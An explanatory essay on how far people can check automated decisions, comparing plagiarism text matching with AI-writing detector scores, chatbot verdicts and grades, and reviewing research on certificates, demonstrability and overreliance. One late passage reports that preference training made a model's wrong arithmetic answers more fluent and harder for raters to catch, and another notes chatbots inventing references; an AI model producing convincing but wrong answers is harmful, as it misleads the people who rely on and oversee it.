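# Verifiability of automated decisions: when the person relying on them can check correctness

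## How text matching differs from a generated verdict

An automated decision is verifiable to the extent that a person relying on it can find out whether that particular decision is correct. Teachers, police officers, lawyers and doctors act daily on computer results such as a list of copied passages, the name of a person whose face resembles one on a video, a summary of earlier court rulings or a draft medical note. Some results come with the material needed to check them, while others are only a verdict, a score or a fluent paragraph without support.

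Schools and universities use both kinds of tool, often within the same software. Services that search for copied text date from the 1990s. The first tool that estimates whether a machine wrote a text appeared in January 2023, according to the teaching centre at the University of Kentucky, and dozens have followed. Turnitin, whose software some 16,000 institutions use to check student work, added such a tool in April 2023 and had run it on more than 250 million papers by June 2024 (Turnitin, 2024).

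### One essay, two reports

Suppose a student hands in an essay on flood defences, and the university's software returns two reports. The similarity report shows a highlighted paragraph of the essay beside a nearly identical one from a 2019 encyclopedia article. The AI-writing report gives a score of 98%.

With the similarity report, the teacher can open the encyclopedia article and compare the two paragraphs. The teacher can confirm the date, then look in the essay for quotation marks or a footnote. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how the software works. If the program is wrong and the two paragraphs have little in common, the teacher can see the mistake by reading them. The student can make the same comparison and reply, for instance by pointing to a footnote the teacher overlooked.

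A teacher has no comparable way to check the score of 98%. Turnitin's AI-writing report highlights sentences, like a similarity report, but shows no source beside them. The highlights mark the sentences that the software classed as machine-written, so they add no evidence beyond the score itself. A teacher who doubts the score has to look for other evidence. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a guide for staff at the University of Wisconsin-Superior, suggests meeting the student, discussing how the essay was written and looking at any change history in the word processor. These steps may well settle who wrote the essay, but the teacher will then have found the answer independently of the score, which only raised the suspicion.

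The teacher in this example is the relying person, who acts on an automated result. The student is the affected person, whom the decision is about and who may want to contest it. The affected person may find it harder than the relying person even to see the result. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, students there cannot see the AI percentage or the highlighted text, although Turnitin notes that an instructor can download the report and share it.

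A case-level check tests whether a particular result is right. A result is verifiable if this check takes no more time, effort or money than the person relying on the result can spare. The definition includes this limit because a claim that would take a month in an archive to confirm is of little help to a teacher with ninety essays to mark.

System-level validation measures how often a system is right on cases where the testers already know the correct answer, called the ground truth. Before each release, Turnitin runs its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT existed. No student used ChatGPT for those papers, so every flag is an error. Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate, the share of human-written papers that it wrongly flags, below 1%. A teacher can't use this rate to determine whether a particular flagged essay is one of the errors. Even the probability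 of an error depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted essays that are machine-written, which nobody knows.

For a real essay, the ground truth is usually missing as well. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) bases its case against detectors in education on this point, but goes a little too far in holding that no outside evidence can conclusively confirm a flag in practice. A student may have saved the chatbot conversation or written the essay in a supervised room, though such evidence is available only by chance and never comes with the score. As a result, a false positive looks identical to a true one, as Webb-Davies points out in *The Question of AI Detection*, a position paper from Oxford's AI Competency Centre.

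A text match concerns two texts that both still exist, whereas an AI-writing score estimates how an essay was written, which usually only the writer saw. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a matched sentence with a publication date held up in hearings, and complains that a detector's number comes without any explanation. Goldbach now sells software that records the writing process and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the way the two kinds of tool work supports it.

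### How text matching finds a shared passage

Text matching searches a collection of documents for passages that also appear in a submitted text, and shows both passages. Turnitin searches billions of web pages, as well as earlier student papers, journals and other publications. Comparing an essay character by character with every document would take far too long, so matching programs compare short numerical summaries of the texts. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes one way to make these summaries. MOSS, a service for finding copied programming assignments, uses a version of it.

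The program first removes differences that do not matter, such as capital letters, spaces and punctuation. It then splits the text into k-grams, which are overlapping sequences of k characters or words, each starting one position after the last. A fixed rule called a hash function turns each k-gram into a number, so identical k-grams always produce the same number. The program keeps a small selection of these numbers as the document's fingerprints and stores each one with its position. When a new essay arrives, the program fingerprints it in the same way, looks up the fingerprints in an index, joins neighbouring matches into longer passages and displays them.

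A reader can follow the procedure by hand with two short sentences, "The river floods the lower town every spring" from the published text and "Each year the river floods the lower town" from the essay. A toy hash function replaces each sequence of three words with the number of letters in each word, so "the river floods" becomes 356.

| | Published sentence | Essay sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the three-word sequences | 356, 563, 635, 354, 545, 456 | 443, 435, 356, 563, 635, 354 |
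| Smallest hash in each window of three | 356, 354, 354, 354 | 356, 356, 356, 354 |
| Fingerprints | 356 (from word 1), 354 (from word 4) | 356 (from word 3), 354 (from word 6) |

The middle row shows the winnowing step. The program slides a window, here three hashes wide, over the list of hashes and keeps the smallest number in each window. Neighbouring windows tend to have the same minimum, so only two of the six hashes remain as fingerprints. Both sentences have the fingerprints 356 and 354. The program uses the stored positions to trace these back to "the river floods" and "the lower town". The second phrase directly follows the first in both texts, so the program joins them into one shared passage of six words.

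The hashes have to be selected carefully. Keeping every tenth hash would fail if a student added a single character at the start, because all later positions would shift. An older method keeps the hashes that are divisible by some number p. This still works after insertions but can leave long stretches of text without a fingerprint. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a run of 29,983 characters in which the older method, with p set to 50, selected no hashes.

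Winnowing rules out such gaps. If two texts share a stretch of at least w + k − 1 units, where w is the width of the window, they also share at least one full window of hashes. The program chooses a fingerprint from each window based only on the window's contents, so it picks the same one from both texts and finds the match. In the toy example, this guarantee covers any shared run of five words. In the web test, which used sequences of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes, it covered any shared run of 149 characters, and the program kept only about 2% of nearly two billion hashes. The inventors also proved that no method that chooses by a window's contents alone can do much better. On random data, winnowing keeps a share of 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, and any such method must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1).

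The toy hash function also turns "the north window" into 356, so an essay on architecture could be matched to the sentence about the river. Real systems use much larger numbers, which make such collisions very rare, and Schleimer and colleagues write that MOSS users had never reported one. Even frequent collisions would be more a nuisance than a danger to the teacher, because the report would show "the north window" beside "the river floods", and anyone could see that the match was wrong. The teacher can check a match by reading the two passages, without having to trust the hashing.

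### Matching on meaning

If a student writes "When the snow melts, the low-lying quarter goes under water," the sentence shares no three-word sequence with the published one, so fingerprinting will find nothing. To catch paraphrase, a program has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, and the network is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar lists. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a large comparison of methods for detecting machine-written text, used a small network that turns any text into 384 numbers. Comparing documents by distance is older than neural embeddings. SCAM, a copy-detection system from 1995, measured the distance between two documents in a space built from the words they contained.

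A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The program reports a match when the cosine exceeds a threshold its designers chose.

A teacher who receives such a match can still read both passages and confirm that they make the same point. It is much harder to tell whether one derives from the other. Anyone who writes about floods in that town will mention snowmelt and the low-lying quarter, so two writers can easily make the same observation independently, though they would hardly ever produce the same 149 characters by chance. There is also no obvious cut-off for how close two meanings must be to indicate copying, whereas Schleimer and colleagues found a fairly sharp boundary for literal matches in informal trials. When k was slightly too small,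 they got many obvious false alarms, and above the boundary the matches were probably copying.

Bassett and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a related practice, in which teachers compare a student's essay with a chatbot's answer to the same question. Two writers who answer the same question and follow the same academic conventions may independently produce similar structures and phrases. This objection also applies to embedding matches, but it weakens as the passages share more details and more unusual ones. If both passages contain the same unusual error, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, and the teacher can point to the error.

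### How an AI-writing detector arrives at a score

An AI-writing detector is a classifier that uses statistical features of a text to estimate whether a machine wrote it. The simplest feature is predictability. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not.

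Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts a whole text. For a text of T words (in practice tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the formula that Baidya and colleagues use can be written as

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on to the end of the text. Suppose that a model gives the four words of a phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the formula amounts to taking the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Now replace the last word with an odd one to which the model gave a probability of 1/2048. The product falls to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16. One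 surprising word in four has quadrupled it.

Chatbots choose words that a language model finds probable, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Baidya and colleagues measured this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT. The median perplexity was 44.3 for the human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. In a second collection, with machine answers from Mistral-7B, the medians were 40.4 and 18.0. Detectors often add a measure of variation, called burstiness, because people mix plain and strange sentences more than machines do.

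These are medians, and the two groups overlap. A person who writes in stock phrases, or in a genre that requires them, produces low-perplexity text without using AI. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. The median for the same human answers was 44.3 under GPT-2 Small and 26.4 under the larger GPT-2 XL. A teacher could in principle recompute an essay's perplexity and match the detector's figure exactly, but that would confirm only the calculation, not who wrote the essay.

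Commercial detectors have mostly moved to trained classifiers. Developers label texts as human-written or machine-written and train a neural network to tell them apart. Turnitin explained in 2024 that perplexity and burstiness miss many long-range patterns in machine writing, so it used a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots. Its training set paired human academic writing with machine-written texts made to mirror it. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a similar strategy for Pangram, another detector.

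A network trained this way learns any feature that separates human text from machine text, whether or not it is relevant. For example, machine answers tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. Otherwise, their classifiers could have scored well by measuring length alone. The user of a finished product cannot tell which features decided a given case.

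Some detectors use features that a person can check. One that Baidya and colleagues built uses more than 60 named features, including the density of phrases such as "in summary". It separated human-written from machine-written texts about as well as the neural networks did when the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. A teacher can count the stock phrases in an essay and agree that there are eleven, but concluding from this that a machine wrote the essay is still a statistical inference that nothing in the essay confirms.

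Since October 2026, Turnitin's model for English has scored each sentence between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and classed those above a threshold as AI. The percentage on the report is the share of evaluated sentences above the threshold. If 49 of an essay's 50 evaluated sentences are above it, the essay receives 98%, whether they exceed it by a lot or a little. This is easy to misread as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. In other detectors, a score of 0.98 does represent the classifier's estimated probability that the text as a whole is AI-generated.

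A detector can also score the same essay differently after an update. When Turnitin updated its Spanish model in May 2026, it left old reports unchanged, and its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, tell users to resubmit a paper if they want the new model's score. Different detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. The two tools disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody can tell which tool is right by rereading the articles. Bassett and colleagues argue that agreement between detectors doesn't settle much either, because detectors that rely on the same statistical signs can make the same mistakes.

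In *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, Turnitin warns instructors against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student. Pangram's makers also strongly discourage using their score as the only arbiter of academic integrity.

### Asking a chatbot

Some teachers, instead of using a detector, paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether it wrote the text. The reply is a generated output, meaning text composed by a language model, as are a chatbot's summaries, grades and explanations. The model produces the reply from the text it is given and patterns fixed during training, which ordinarily don't include the conversation in which a student may have requested the essay. However confident it sounds, the reply doesn't come from a search of past conversations. The company that runs the chatbot may keep logs, and searching them for the essay's sentences would be text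 matching, where any match could be shown in a dated record.

Bassett and colleagues state flatly that language models cannot recognise their own outputs. Baidya and colleagues have some evidence for this from a test in which Mistral-7B sorted its own answers from human ones in one of their collections. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance. This does not show that no model could learn to spot its own style, because Mistral-7B is a small, old model and the same researchers report that badly designed prompts had lowered another model's results to a similar level. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 0.91 on the same collection. A current model may well do better, but it would still be judging style, as a detector does, and the teacher would again have an estimate with nothing to check it against.

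The procedure for GPT-4o-mini also shows how easily a generated output can look like a record. The researchers had the model score seven features, such as personal voice and structural neatness, before it gave a total between 0 and 100. A teacher would see a completed form, but the model generated the part-scores in the same way as the total. When the researchers also had it write out its reasoning on each feature, its performance on that collection fell from 0.91 to 0.77, though on a smaller sample of 50 texts.

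A grade from a chatbot is also a generated verdict. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to grade an essay on flood defences, and it gives 62 out of 100, including 14 out of 20 for structure. The chatbot did not reach the 14 by adding up points, and it may give 12 if asked again. But if it adds that the fourth paragraph gives rainfall figures without a source, the teacher can check that paragraph. A single generated answer may therefore combine checkable remarks with a mark that no one can check, and a correct remark about the rainfall figures does little to establish that 62 is the right mark.

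### What a match leaves open

A verifiable match shows only that two texts share words, though people often take it to prove more. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and a match alone does not establish that. Turnitin says that it does not check for plagiarism. Its similarity score is the percentage of a paper that matches text in its database, including properly cited quotations, bibliography entries and common phrases. The company therefore names no acceptable score and says that a person must always review the matches. Teesside University likewise tells academics, in *Understanding the contents of a Similarity report*, to interpret each match in context.

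The software can help with the sorting. Turnitin's report divides matches into four groups according to whether the student used quotation marks and an in-text citation. MOSS ignores matches with material that the instructor has submitted as expected in every student's work, such as code handed out with the assignment. These aids filter out innocent matches, but someone still has to judge the rest. In the example, the teacher has to decide whether the student acknowledged the paragraph that the report shows is shared with the encyclopedia.

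A match also does not show who copied from whom. Dates can help, since an encyclopedia article from 2019 cannot have been copied from an essay a student wrote this year. But the student and the encyclopedia may both have taken the paragraph from an older government leaflet, which would change the accusation, though perhaps not the outcome. The matching text may even be the student's own, if an earlier draft is in the collection. Each of these explanations refers to a document that somebody can produce, so the affected person can contest the result on its merits.

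The absence of a match is a much weaker result, because it means only that the program found no sufficiently long shared passage in the documents it searched. The student may have copied from a printed book that the collection lacks, bought the essay from a ghostwriter, or translated an article from another language. The program also misses thorough paraphrases and most chatbot text, since its wording is usually new. A similarity score of 0% is therefore a bare verdict, which the teacher could check only by searching everything the program did not.

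Even a positive match loses its advantage if it is reported without the matching passages. An official who sees only "34% similarity" beside a student's name can check no more than one who sees "98% AI", though the first official can still ask for the passages behind the score. Schleimer and colleagues learned from running MOSS that its users found overlap percentages useful, but found it far more useful to see the matches marked in the original text.

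A generated answer can also be checked if it names and quotes its source. Suppose a chatbot says that the third paragraph comes from the encyclopedia's article on levees and quotes the sentence. The teacher can open the article and look for it. If the sentence is there, the teacher has the same evidence that a similarity report would have supplied, even though a language model pointed to it. If it is missing, the claim fails. Finding the quotation confirms only that the source contains those words, not that the source is reliable or supports the chatbot's conclusion.

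The same test works on the student's own references. Chatbots sometimes invent publications, so teachers have come to treat an invented reference as a sign of AI use. Bassett and colleagues accept that it is suggestive, but point out that submitting fabricated references is misconduct whether or not AI made them up. A teacher can look up the cited article without a detector, and if neither the title nor the journal exists, the student can check that result too.

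## What makes an answer easier to check than to produce

Confirming an answer is often much less work than finding it. A teacher can find out in a minute whether a cited article on levees exists, but would need weeks to read everything written on the subject. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a theory of AI advice on this difference. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only insofar as it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that it matters far less whether the explanation is easy to understand or describes how the system reached its conclusion.

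Fok and Weld count an AI as helping only when the person and the AI together get more answers right than either gets alone, which they call complementary performance. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will also score 90%, no better than the system alone. To do better, the person has to catch some of the system's errors without rejecting its correct answers, which requires a way to tell them apart.

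### Certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person who doubts this would have to explore one dead end after another. If the program also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and check that it never crosses a wall. The drawn path is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone confirm an answer faster than they could find it.

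They compare the maze with NP-complete problems, which have no known fast general method of solution, although a proposed solution is quick to check. One such problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If the list is 13, 22, 37, 41, 58, 64 and the total is 123, a person may have to try dozens of the 63 possible combinations to find an answer. Checking the answer 22, 37 and 64 takes only two additions. A list of 40 numbers has about a trillion combinations, but checking a proposed one never takes more than 39 additions. The comparison with mazes is limited because a computer solves ordinary mazes quickly, whereas the drawn path saves work for a person solving the maze by eye.

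Such certificates often work in only one direction. If the drawn path crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have another way out. Likewise, 22, 37 and 58 add up to 117, which rules out that combination but no others. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. A similarity report has the same limit, since it shows the source of a match but provides no evidence for a score of 0%.

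A small change in the question can also mean that a certificate no longer proves the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the program must identify the closest. It recommends one and draws a path of 40 steps. The person can confirm that this exit is at most 40 steps away, but not that the others are further. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would solve the problem. It would solve only part of it, because the person would still have to trust that the program had found the shortest paths. A valid path of 55 steps to another exit does not prove that no path of 35 steps leads there.

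A counterexample from July 2026 is about as checkable as an answer can be. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first one, so two inputs can never share an output. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false, in a post so casual that it became the headline of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Working with the AI model Claude Fable, Alpöge had found this map:

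$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2. The first line then gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two inputs have the same output, so the map has no inverse. Checking that the determinant is constant takes longer by hand, but it is routine calculus, and the determinant is −2.

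The map was harder to find than to check. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick and says the map was highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The determinant of a map of this degree can have up to 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and here all of them are zero. A single polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement, so nobody had to trust Alpöge or the AI.

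This certificate, two inputs with the same output, can refute a general claim, but no number of well-behaved maps could have proved it. The calculation also doesn't explain why such a map exists. Tao writes that the map looks like a massive miracle in this form, and he spends the rest of the post working out the reason for it. Mathematicians could therefore be certain of the answer before they understood it, which fits Fok and Weld's view that verifying and understanding are separate achievements.

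### Highlighted words

Certificates like these are rare outside mathematics and puzzles. Explanations more often highlight the words that support an answer. Fok and Weld give two examples to show that whether a person can check the answer depends little on this format.

If someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, it might answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence saying so in a trusted reference work. The person can check the answer by reading that sentence. Checking is harder when the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. In one example, the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and finally calls the film terrible. The AI wrongly answers "positive" and highlights the praise. A person who reads only the highlighted words will agree with the mistake, because those words are in the review and are positive. To catch the mistake,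 the person has to read the whole review, which is as much work as judging it without the AI.

The highlighted sentence about Einstein is enough on its own if the source is reliable, but the highlighted praise is only part of the evidence, and the rest may outweigh it.

Fok and Weld describe two ways these weaker explanations mislead people. When an AI is wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, the explanation conceals the error. When it is right for a bad reason, a person who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even a person who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch.

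### The 29 results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 task results from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. They judged that the AI's explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow verification and the people with the AI showed no such gain. In the remaining three, they showed a gain without verification, but people who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score did just as well, so the explanations added nothing.

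This very clean pattern depends on how Fok and Weld sorted the explanations. They give no procedure for deciding whether an explanation "enables verification", such as having someone classify the experiments without seeing the results. Knowing which teams had succeeded could easily have influenced how they classified borderline cases.

Two of the experiments allow a rough test because both used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about stories of about 5,000 words. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer each question with help from a chatbot that had the story. Participants scored 77% with the chatbot and 49% without it, while the model alone scored 67% at best. Many asked the chatbot for a quotation and looked it up in the story. The table lists this experiment as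 allowing verification.

In the other experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to choose between two answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Each answer came with a written argument and up to three quotations, which readers could click to see in the story. The table lists this experiment as not allowing verification, although clicking on a quotation is, if anything, easier than asking a chatbot for one.

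The classification can be defended because Parrish and colleagues paid writers to argue for the answer they were assigned, right or wrong. Both sides had genuine quotations, so finding one in the story did not show which answer was correct. But the detailed results fit the theory better than the table does. People did best with the quotations alone, which they could check, and adding the arguments, which they could not check, brought no clear benefit.

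The successes also need careful interpretation. Bowman and colleagues based their figures on four participants per task, after excluding a fifth participant who had done far better than the others without help. They found a similar gain on exam questions from the MMLU collection, where participants scored 75% with the chatbot and 57% alone, while the model alone scored 66%. With no story to consult, participants asked about each answer option separately, restarted the conversation and watched for contradictions. This is a useful test of the chatbot's consistency, but it does not verify an answer. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), which the table also classes as allowing verification, found that explanations, including passages retrieved as evidence, helped people spot wrong answers but could also mislead them into accepting some.

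Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory itself. They imagine an ideal reasoner who sees everything about a case and knows how it all relates to the truth. This reasoner learns nothing new from an explanation that software computes from the same case. But real people overlook things, and an explanation may help them by drawing attention to what they missed, whether or not it verifies the answer. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlighted words, by 8 with similar examples and by 7 with words highlighted at random.

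None of these aids lets a reader verify that a review is deceptive, so the result counts against the broad claim that only verifiable explanations are useful. Random highlights carry no information about deception, so perhaps they only made people read more closely. The result doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because people who do better with these aids than without them may still do no better than the AI alone.

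A certificate can save work or add information. An ideal reasoner could find the path through a maze from the maze alone, so drawing the path only saves work. A similarity report also adds information, because the matching passage comes from a document that the teacher may never have seen.

### Showing the answer to someone else

A teacher who accuses a student also has to convince others, including the student and perhaps a panel. Psychologists studied this problem in groups long before AI advice existed. As Fok and Weld recount, Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the idea of a demonstrable answer in 1980, meaning one that a group member who has it can show the others is correct. Demonstrability has four conditions, which the table applies to the two reports on the flood-defence essay.

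| Condition | Similarity report | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| The group shares a language or a set of rules for the problem | Everyone can read both passages and knows what quotation marks mean | Everyone can read "98%", but there are no shared rules for getting from the essay to the verdict |
| The group has enough information to reach the answer | Yes, as to whether the passages match; not always as to who copied from whom | No, unless someone has a record of how the student wrote the essay |
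| Members who could not find the answer can recognise it when they see it | Yes; nobody could search billions of pages, but anyone can compare two paragraphs | No; a false flag looks the same as a true one |
| The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it | Yes; the teacher can put the two passages side by side in minutes | Often not; a student who wrote the essay alone may have nothing to show |

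The last cell covers the case where a detector wrongly flags a student's essay. Only the student knows for certain that the flag is wrong. The student has a strong reason to prove it but may be unable to because no drafts exist.

Laughlin and Adamopoulos placed tasks on a scale from intellective ones, which have a demonstrably correct answer, to judgmental ones, which depend on evaluation or taste. Laughlin and Alan Ellis later found that one member with the right answer was enough for a group to solve an intellective task, provided that the answer was demonstrable. Giving an essay a mark of 62 is a judgmental task. Working out who wrote the essay fits neither end of the scale, because it has a correct answer that the group may be unable to demonstrate.

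The table's entries are based on the definitions, not on measurements. For decades there was no way to measure demonstrability, according to Nathan Meikle, who revisited the concept with Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022). The University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) describes a 12-item questionnaire that about 200 people used to rate a team they had worked in. Such a questionnaire records whether people feel able to demonstrate an answer, and teachers might feel that way about a detector score without good reason.

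### What stands in the way of a check

Sometimes the person checking has no correct answer to compare against. When a court asks whether a defendant will reoffend, the answer doesn't exist yet, and Fok and Weld point out that chance will partly decide it. For the essay, the answer exists, but often only in the student's memory. Checking it then requires a record kept while the student was writing, which more time or a better-qualified teacher can't replace.

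In other cases, anyone with the right training can see whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A radiologist would be alarmed, but a person who can't tell where the lung ends would notice nothing wrong. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment accepted false statements from the chatbot because they knew too little about the subject. A teacher who can't read Hungarian has the same problem when a similarity report points to a Hungarian source, and can solve it by asking a colleague who reads the language.

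Finally, a competent person may lack the time to check. Any fluent adult can answer the QuALITY questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. A lawyer can read every ruling that an AI summary mentions, but forty rulings would take most of a week. A certificate, such as a page number for each claim, helps here and may help even if it is incomplete. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would be enough, since the person can easily find the rest.

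### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when it pays to check. Let e be the chance that a result is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong result, d the chance that the check reveals the error, and c the cost of the check. Acting without a check costs e × L on average. With a check, the average cost is c plus e × (1 − d) × L for the errors that slip through. Checking is the cheaper course when

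$$e \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose that one in ten of the passages marked in a similarity report is innocent, and that accusing an innocent student leads to 1,200 minutes of letters and hearings for everyone involved. Comparing the passages and looking for a footnote takes 5 minutes and reveals 95% of the innocent cases. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 1,200 × 0.95 = 114 minutes per marked passage. It would still save more time than it takes if only one marked passage in 200 were innocent.

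If a detector score has the same chance of error and the same loss, rereading the essay for 10 minutes might reveal 1% of the errors, which saves 1.2 minutes on average and isn't worthwhile. Spending an hour interviewing the student and going through drafts might reveal 60%, which saves 72 minutes and is just worthwhile. The formula doesn't cover what to do when no check is worthwhile. A teacher who skips the rereading and makes the accusation anyway still causes an average loss of 120 minutes. The calculation also leaves out the loss when a check leads the person to reject a correct result.

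Missing ground truth and missing expertise both lower d. Expertise varies from person to person, but missing ground truth keeps d near zero for everyone. Lack of time affects c instead.

An error often harms someone other than the person who does the checking. The student may lose most of the 1,200 minutes and suffer the distress, while the teacher does the checking. If the teacher's share is 40 minutes, the check saves the teacher only 0.1 × 40 × 0.95 = 3.8 minutes, so a teacher who considered nothing else would not spend 5 minutes opening the source.

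People seem to roughly weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also drew its path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, which is accepting an automated result when it is wrong.

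The drawn path made no difference in small mazes, presumably because people could solve them about as easily as they could check the path. It had no clear effect in medium-sized mazes either, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were on a 50 by 50 grid. Another group received the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and relied on the AI's wrong answers about as much as people who saw no path. The directions contained everything needed to check the answer, but tracing them through the maze was too much work. None of the 15 people shown a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer.

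Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The experiments used a game with small sums at stake and an AI whose path always exposed its errors. Real systems rarely make their errors so visible, and the researchers doubt that the results carry over directly to decisions in medicine or law.

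A language model's written reasoning is a less dependable certificate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments and may well be chance. The students could evidently judge most answers without the reasoning, so it saved them little work. When language models had to judge the same answers without thinking first, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%.

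The same researchers compared seven models by how well their reasoning helped raters, here other language models, tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to do worst. Further training can also make a model's answers harder to check. Raters who saw one small model's reasoning caught 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that had fooled them without it. After the model was further trained on human preferences, they caught 60%, probably because its wrong answers had become more fluent. In the formula, such training lowers e, the chance of an error, but may also lower d, the chance of catching one.

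### After the check

A check that exposes a wrong answer does not necessarily supply the right one. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether its answer is correct. They accept its correct answers and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Avery's expected score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. The perfect check raises Avery's score by two percentage points and Blake's by five, and Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

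Under a common definition of good reliance on AI, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, people should accept the AI's answer when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. They consider this a poor standard, partly because nobody can apply it until the truth is known. It can also grade identical decisions differently. If two loan applications have exactly the same details but only one borrower repays, then by this standard a bank that followed the AI's advice on both was right in one case and wrong in the other.

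They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should accept the AI's answer when they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time and consults a system that is right 99.999% of the time should normally follow it, and doing so is not a mistake even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. The AI in the maze experiments was right 80% of the time, so by this standard a participant who would have done worse alone in a large maze and couldn't check the answer had good reason to accept it, even in the cases that count as overreliance.

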